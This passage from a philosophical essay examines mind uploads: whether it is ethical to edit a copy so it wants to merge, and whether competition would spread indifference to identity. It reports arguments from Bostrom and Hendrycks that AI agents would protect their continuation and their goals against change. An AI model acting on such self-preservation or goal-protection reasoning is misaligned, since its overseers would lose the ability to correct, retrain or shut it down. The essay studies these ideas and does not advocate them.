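Philosophers have debated a similar case, the creation of beings who want to serve. In *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe*, the novelist Douglas Adams imagines an animal that was bred to want to be eaten and recommends its own shoulder to diners. One diner is appalled, and another replies that this is better than eating an animal that doesn't want to be eaten. Steve Petersen, who later defended hive minds with Danaher, argues in *Designing People to Serve* (2012) that it need not be wrong to make artificial people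 who enjoy doing our chores. He reasons that nobody chooses their first desires, which come from evolution and parents, and that a desire is no less one's own if an engineer supplied it. The new person also can't complain of having lost a different life, he argues, because without the design someone else, or nobody, would have existed.

In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020), Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza reply with the example of a conscious space probe built to want to fly into the Sun for the sake of science. Although the probe goes gladly, they think its makers have done wrong, because a being whose life matters as much as a human's should be able to appreciate that it does, and the makers have prevented the probe from doing so. Schwitzgebel and Garza would allow such beings to exist only if the beings had proper self-respect and were free to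 explore other values.

Petersen's argument is more convincing for laundry than for death. Someone who enjoys folding shirts loses little by doing it, while the probe loses everything it would otherwise have had. Whether the edited copy is more like the shirt folder or the probe depends on what merging does to him. If Parfit is right that fusion can preserve much of what matters, the copy may be giving up something closer to a career than a life, and a strong wish to avoid merging might have been a mistake anyway. If merging is death, the copy is like the probe. His not minding doesn't settle the matter, because death would still deprive him of years he would have enjoyed. Similarly, a depressed teenager who has stopped caring whether he lives has as much to lose as he did when he cared.

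The operators could give the copy's agreement more weight by telling him what they removed and why, letting him talk to Albert, waiting a year, and offering to restore the wish whenever he asked. If he still chose to merge, his choice would be well informed. But the edit would have shaped the mind making that choice, and he might decline to have the wish restored because he lacks it. Albert would face a similar problem if offered the chance to have the wish removed, because he would judge the offer while he still had it.

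Albert's own reasons for not merging are a stronger objection to his plan than anything about the copy. If he thinks merging would be no great loss, he could merge himself. If he refuses because he thinks it would be death, he is arranging for someone very like him to die in his place, after removing that person's objection to it. He can defend the plan only if he thinks merging is bad for those who object to it and harmless for those who don't. That view is possible, but Albert would need a better reason to hold it than that it lets him have the benefits of merging without the risk. He could avoid the question by giving Bob only his knowledge of economics.

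## Whether competition would favour minds that lack the preference

Sotala and Valpola argue that in a population of uploads, minds that don't care about preserving their identity might come to outnumber those that do. The barrier to merging could then weaken even if Albert never agreed to merge, because minds like his would make up a shrinking share of the population.

Among humans, they point out, being good at earning money does little to spread a person's skills or values. A top lawyer may have no children while someone on the minimum wage has three, and children don't reliably adopt their parents' values. An upload could spend its wages on renting computers to run copies of itself, or an employer could pay for the right to copy it. The copies could start work at once, with all the upload's skills and preferences. If the best worker in a profession were a tenth of a percent more effective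 than the second best, and allowed unlimited copying, employers might copy only that worker.

If minds willing to merge earned more, because they could combine their knowledge and trust each other, they could pay for more copies of themselves. The copies would inherit the willingness, and indifference to identity would spread. Sotala and Valpola compare such minds to bacteria, which pick up useful genes from one another. Guarding a strict genetic identity would only hinder a bacterium's survival and replication, and a mind that refused useful memories to stay itself would be at a similar disadvantage. Eventually minds might share so many memories that it would make more sense to track the success of each core preference than that of each mind. A mind that wanted only to replicate would then have an advantage over one that also had another goal, such as protecting a landmark.

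The argument about wages goes back to *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994). Hanson imagines a contract lawyer who agrees to be copied whenever the copy could earn enough to find its life worth living. Even a few such lawyers would keep copying themselves until wages fell close to the lowest any of them would accept, and a large share of all contract lawyers might then be copies of one person. Hanson expects selection to favour uploads who think of a copy's end as no worse than forgetting a party. He expects uploads who made copies just because they liked having them to spread quickly at first, then lose out to those whose copies earned a better return.

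### A small advantage over many periods

Suppose that willing minds start as 1% of the population and grow by 20% in each period, while the rest grow by 10%. (These numbers are invented.) At first there are 99 unwilling minds for every willing one, and the ratio of willing to unwilling rises by a factor of 1.2/1.1 each period. The two groups are equal after *n* periods, when

(1.2/1.1)^*n* = 99, so *n* = ln 99 / ln(1.2/1.1) ≈ 53.

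After another 53 periods, the willing make up about 99%.

The unwilling minds grow in number in this example rather than dying out. Of the 100 original minds, the one willing mind becomes about 15,700 after 53 periods, and the 99 unwilling ones become about 15,500. But if a hardware shortage kept the total population at 100, the same change in shares would reduce the unwilling from 99 to about 50, and later to one.

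The speed depends heavily on the size of the advantage and on how many of the willing there are at the start. If the unwilling grew by 19% instead of 10%, the willing would need about 549 periods to make up half the population. At the original growth rates, they would need only eight periods if they started as a third of the population.

### Groups of copies that sacrifice themselves

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that selection would favour groups of related uploads whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Such a "superorganism" could give each short task to a new, disposable copy of a member, taken when that member was most alert. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold for tasks of under an hour or so. The group could also train thousands of copies by different methods, keep the best and delete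 the rest. Once copying had driven wages down to the cost of hardware, even a modest advantage would let a superorganism outbid uploads unwilling to sacrifice themselves for the computers they need to stay alive.

Shulman doesn't think the members would need unusual views. In a 2009 survey he cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that people survive teletransportation, and slightly fewer thought that they die. The members wouldn't have to be indifferent to their identity either. He suggests that a soldier who would die for her country might do so a hundred million times if other copies could take up her projects and commitments.

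But the members of his superorganisms stay separate instead of merging, and they accept deletion, so he is arguing that competition favours copies who accept their own end. That would remove one objection to merging, but it wouldn't give anyone a reason to merge.

Hanson replies in *Shulman On Superorgs* that most of these gains don't require shared values. Loyalty is often strong within organisms and small teams but much weaker within species and nations, which suggests that sharing values on a large scale is difficult. Copies that adapt to different jobs may also come to want different things. A group could avoid this by using only short-lived copies of a single version, but it would lose much of what specialists learn, and there may be no easy way to merge specialists back into one mind. Property, contracts and trade already let people with different values work together. An upload could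 agree before copying that the copy's life will end when it can no longer pay for its hardware.

Such contracts face the problem Albert has with Al, who may reject on waking what Albert had accepted. Still, an operator can switch off a computer without the copy's cooperation, whereas two minds may have to cooperate for months to merge. Contracts could therefore substitute for loyalty within a superorganism more easily than they could secure a merger. They also weaken the case for merging to create trust, since partners who can enforce an agreement have less to fear from each other. But they do little to help an economist and a physicist who don't know which questions to ask each other.

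### Minds that care about goals instead of themselves

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, describes a similar end state without relying on selection. The artificial agents he considers need not value their own survival for its own sake. Most would still have a reason to survive, because an agent that still exists can usually do more for its goals. But an agent that can make exact duplicates of itself may have little such reason to keep one particular body or program running. Such agents might swap memories, download skills and rebuild their personalities until they resembled a "functional soup" more than a society of persons. Bostrom suggests that for some purposes it might be better to count such minds by their final goals than by their bodies or memories.

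*Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) makes the related proposal that if an AI system's welfare depends on its goals and commitments, two copies with the same commitments have the same interests, and a thousand copies don't have a thousand times as much at stake as one. It allows an exception for an agent committed to the continuation of one particular copy, as Albert is.

Bostrom's agents would not necessarily be eager to merge. He argues that they would have an even more basic reason to protect their final goals than to protect themselves, since an agent whose goals change will stop working for the old ones. Such an agent would have reason to avoid a merger that might alter its goals, even if it did not mind losing its identity. Uploads, by contrast, start as copies of humans, who usually value survival for its own sake, and Bostrom notes that they might inherit their originals' motives.

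Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, disputes the idea that capable minds would become indifferent to themselves, predicting that highly capable AIs will come to care whether their own pattern continues, including their memories, character and relationships. He argues that a system unconcerned about being shut down would be worse at pursuing almost any lasting objective. That seems right, but it is a better reason for a mind to care about its objective's future than about its own, since a different mind with the same objective would pursue it just as well.

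### Whether merging pays

Sotala and Valpola's prediction depends on merging being profitable. If a merged mind needs as much hardware as two separate minds, it has to earn more than both of them together. If Albert and Bob each earn 10 and pay 8 for hardware, they have 4 left between them for new copies. If they merge into Albob, who earns 19 and pays 16, Albob earns far more than either man did but has only 3 left. Albob would have to earn more than 20 or use less hardware, which might be possible if it could store the knowledge both men shared only once.

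The work of merging two minds, Albert and Bob, has to be done only once. They might need years to learn to think as one, but an employer could then copy the merged mind, Albob, as easily as Albert. One very successful merger could make up for many failed ones.

Merging with anyone who offers would be dangerous, though. Sotala and Valpola warn that someone could deliberately create a flawed mind and send it to join an enemy's merger. Competition should therefore favour some caution about partners. Bacteria are also less open than the comparison suggests, since many have enzymes that cut up foreign DNA. And if memory transfer provides most of the gain in knowledge, minds that trade memories but keep their identities might compete successfully with minds that merge.

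### Inheritance and law

The willingness to merge also has to pass from one generation of copies to the next. Ordinary copying would preserve it almost perfectly, but a merger can produce preferences that neither original mind had. Albob might be so pleased with its new identity that it refuses to merge again.

Suppose that in each period of the growth example, a fraction *m* of the willing minds come to value their identity and stop being willing. The number of willing minds then grows by a factor of 1.2(1 − *m*), which exceeds 1.1 only while *m* is below one twelfth, or about 8.3%. If 1% switch each period, the willing level off at 88% of the population. If 5% switch, they level off at 40%, so the barrier remains for most minds.

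Harris (2026) proves more general results about imperfect inheritance in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*. In a standard model of biological evolution, average reproductive success is certain to rise only if there is no mutation. When AIs design their own successors, average reproductive success can fall towards zero. But Harris shows that it converges on the highest level the population can reach if reproductive success has an upper limit and every system has at least some fixed chance of starting a line of exact copies. Uploads could probably meet the second condition by running saved files. Once a merger had produced a successful mind that was still willing to merge, exact copies of that mind could spread without the losses in the example.

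Uploads might also change the values their copies inherit. Shulman points out that if an upload cares equally about two future copies, it will probably want them to care equally about each other. Even a mind that cares only about its own successors may therefore have reason to make them less selfish.

Governments could restrict merging, but Sotala and Valpola doubt that a ban would have much effect if merging were very profitable and hard to police. Shulman adds that economies of uploads might double in size every few weeks, so a country that allowed self-sacrificing copies could soon dominate its rivals. Other countries might drop their rules to keep up. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) similarly thinks that regulating copying would require strong global coordination and surveillance.

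A tax might be easier to enforce than a ban. In the growth example, a tax that took half of what willing minds spend on new copies would cut their growth from 20% to 10% and remove their advantage. Countries that imposed it would still face competition from those that did not. Custom could also slow merging without any new law. If nobody knew whether Albert's contracts still bound Albob, customers might prefer to hire minds that had never merged.

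### Willing to be copied but not to merge

The enormous advantage in Sotala and Valpola's example of the best worker comes from allowing copies, not from being willing to merge. Albert allows copies but refuses to merge, and someone else might want to merge with her husband but hate the idea of being duplicated. Selection for copying could even favour attachment to one's identity, since someone who values himself highly may want many copies of himself to exist.

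Hanson's work supports only the part of the argument about copying. His 1994 article places the merging of copies after the period he describes, and his talk *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds* (Hanson, 2012) assumes that nobody can merge copies once they have diverged. Competition might therefore shape uploads' attitudes to copying long before merging became possible.

Willingness to merge could still spread if it usually came with willingness to be copied. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, show how a trait can change because it is linked to another. They had groups of 20 AI agents solve arithmetic problems, and replaced those that went bankrupt with altered copies of the most profitable. One version charged agents by the amount of text they wrote but did not penalise wrong answers. Accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, because agents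 that wrote less also made more mistakes.

Attitudes to copying and merging may be linked in people who agree with Parfit that identity is not what matters, but probably not in people who accept copying only because the original survives. Nobody knows which group would be larger among uploads.

### What it costs to keep one copy

Even if merging gives minds an advantage, competition may not favour complete indifference to identity. The wish "I must continue" forfeits that advantage because every copy inherits it and refuses to merge. A group of copies that wants at least one of them to continue can leave one out and merge the rest.

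Hanson expects the cost of running an upload to be roughly proportional to its speed, and in his 2012 talk he describes retirement at a thousandth of normal speed. If a group of a hundred working copies kept one more in reserve at that speed, its hardware costs would rise by one part in 100,000. A totally indifferent group would save that money, but the saving is tiny compared with the differences in growth that the argument depends on. A group that kept a reserve could also update it often, since Hanson estimates in *The Age of Em* that uploads could afford to save a file at least every five minutes of their own experience.

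Hendrycks gives a formula that fits this kind of preference. An agent adds up the wellbeing *w* of every entity, weighted by how much of the agent's own pattern that entity carries, *c*:

*S* = Σ *c* × *w*.

In his simplified version, entities that carry the same information share the credit for it equally. Suppose a thousand identical copies each have a wellbeing of 1, and nobody else carries any of their pattern. Each copy has a *c* of 0.001, so the total is 1,000 × 0.001 × 1 = 1. If 999 of them end, the last has a *c* of 1 and the total is still 1, but if that one ends too, the total falls to zero. An agent that followed this formula could send 999 fresh copies to merge without lowering the total, and would still protect the last one.

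Competition could therefore make "I must continue" rare among working uploads while barely affecting the more abstract wish. The main exception is an upload that cannot afford even a slow copy or a reliable file, and so might have to choose between its identity and its income. Minds like Albert need not disappear either. Hanson suggests in a 1994 article that people who upload but resist copying could live almost forever on their investments, as a rich but shrinking minority.

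### Whether the outcome would be good

Even if indifference to identity spreads, that would not show that it is better than the attitude it replaces, because selection among uploads favours whatever traits help them pay for more copies. Sotala and Valpola leave open whether the long-run results of merging would be desirable.

Shulman worries that competition could push uploads into risky changes to their minds, and eventually produce a population that earlier humans and uploads would have thought worthless. He also thinks superorganisms might help prevent this, because copies that regularly return to the same saved state could enforce treaties without their loyalties drifting. Such copies could also staff the police force of a permanent dictatorship, however.

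Hanson is more optimistic. He expects selection to favour people who value life even when it is hard, and he asks readers of *The Age of Em* to see that world as its inhabitants would. If the inhabitants were happy, that would be good evidence that their lives were going well, but much weaker evidence that they had lost nothing by ceasing to care about their identity, because minds that still cared would have left fewer copies and so fewer of them would be there to object.

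How the preference becomes rare also matters. If willing minds make more copies of themselves, nobody has to give up a wish. But if wages fall until Albert must either merge or lose the computer he runs on, he may agree only because he has no tolerable alternative. Sotala and Valpola ask whether merging should be restricted to prevent such pressure. A government could instead guarantee every upload enough hardware to keep running. This would cost very little at a thousandth of normal speed, although Albert would experience less than nine hours in a calendar year.
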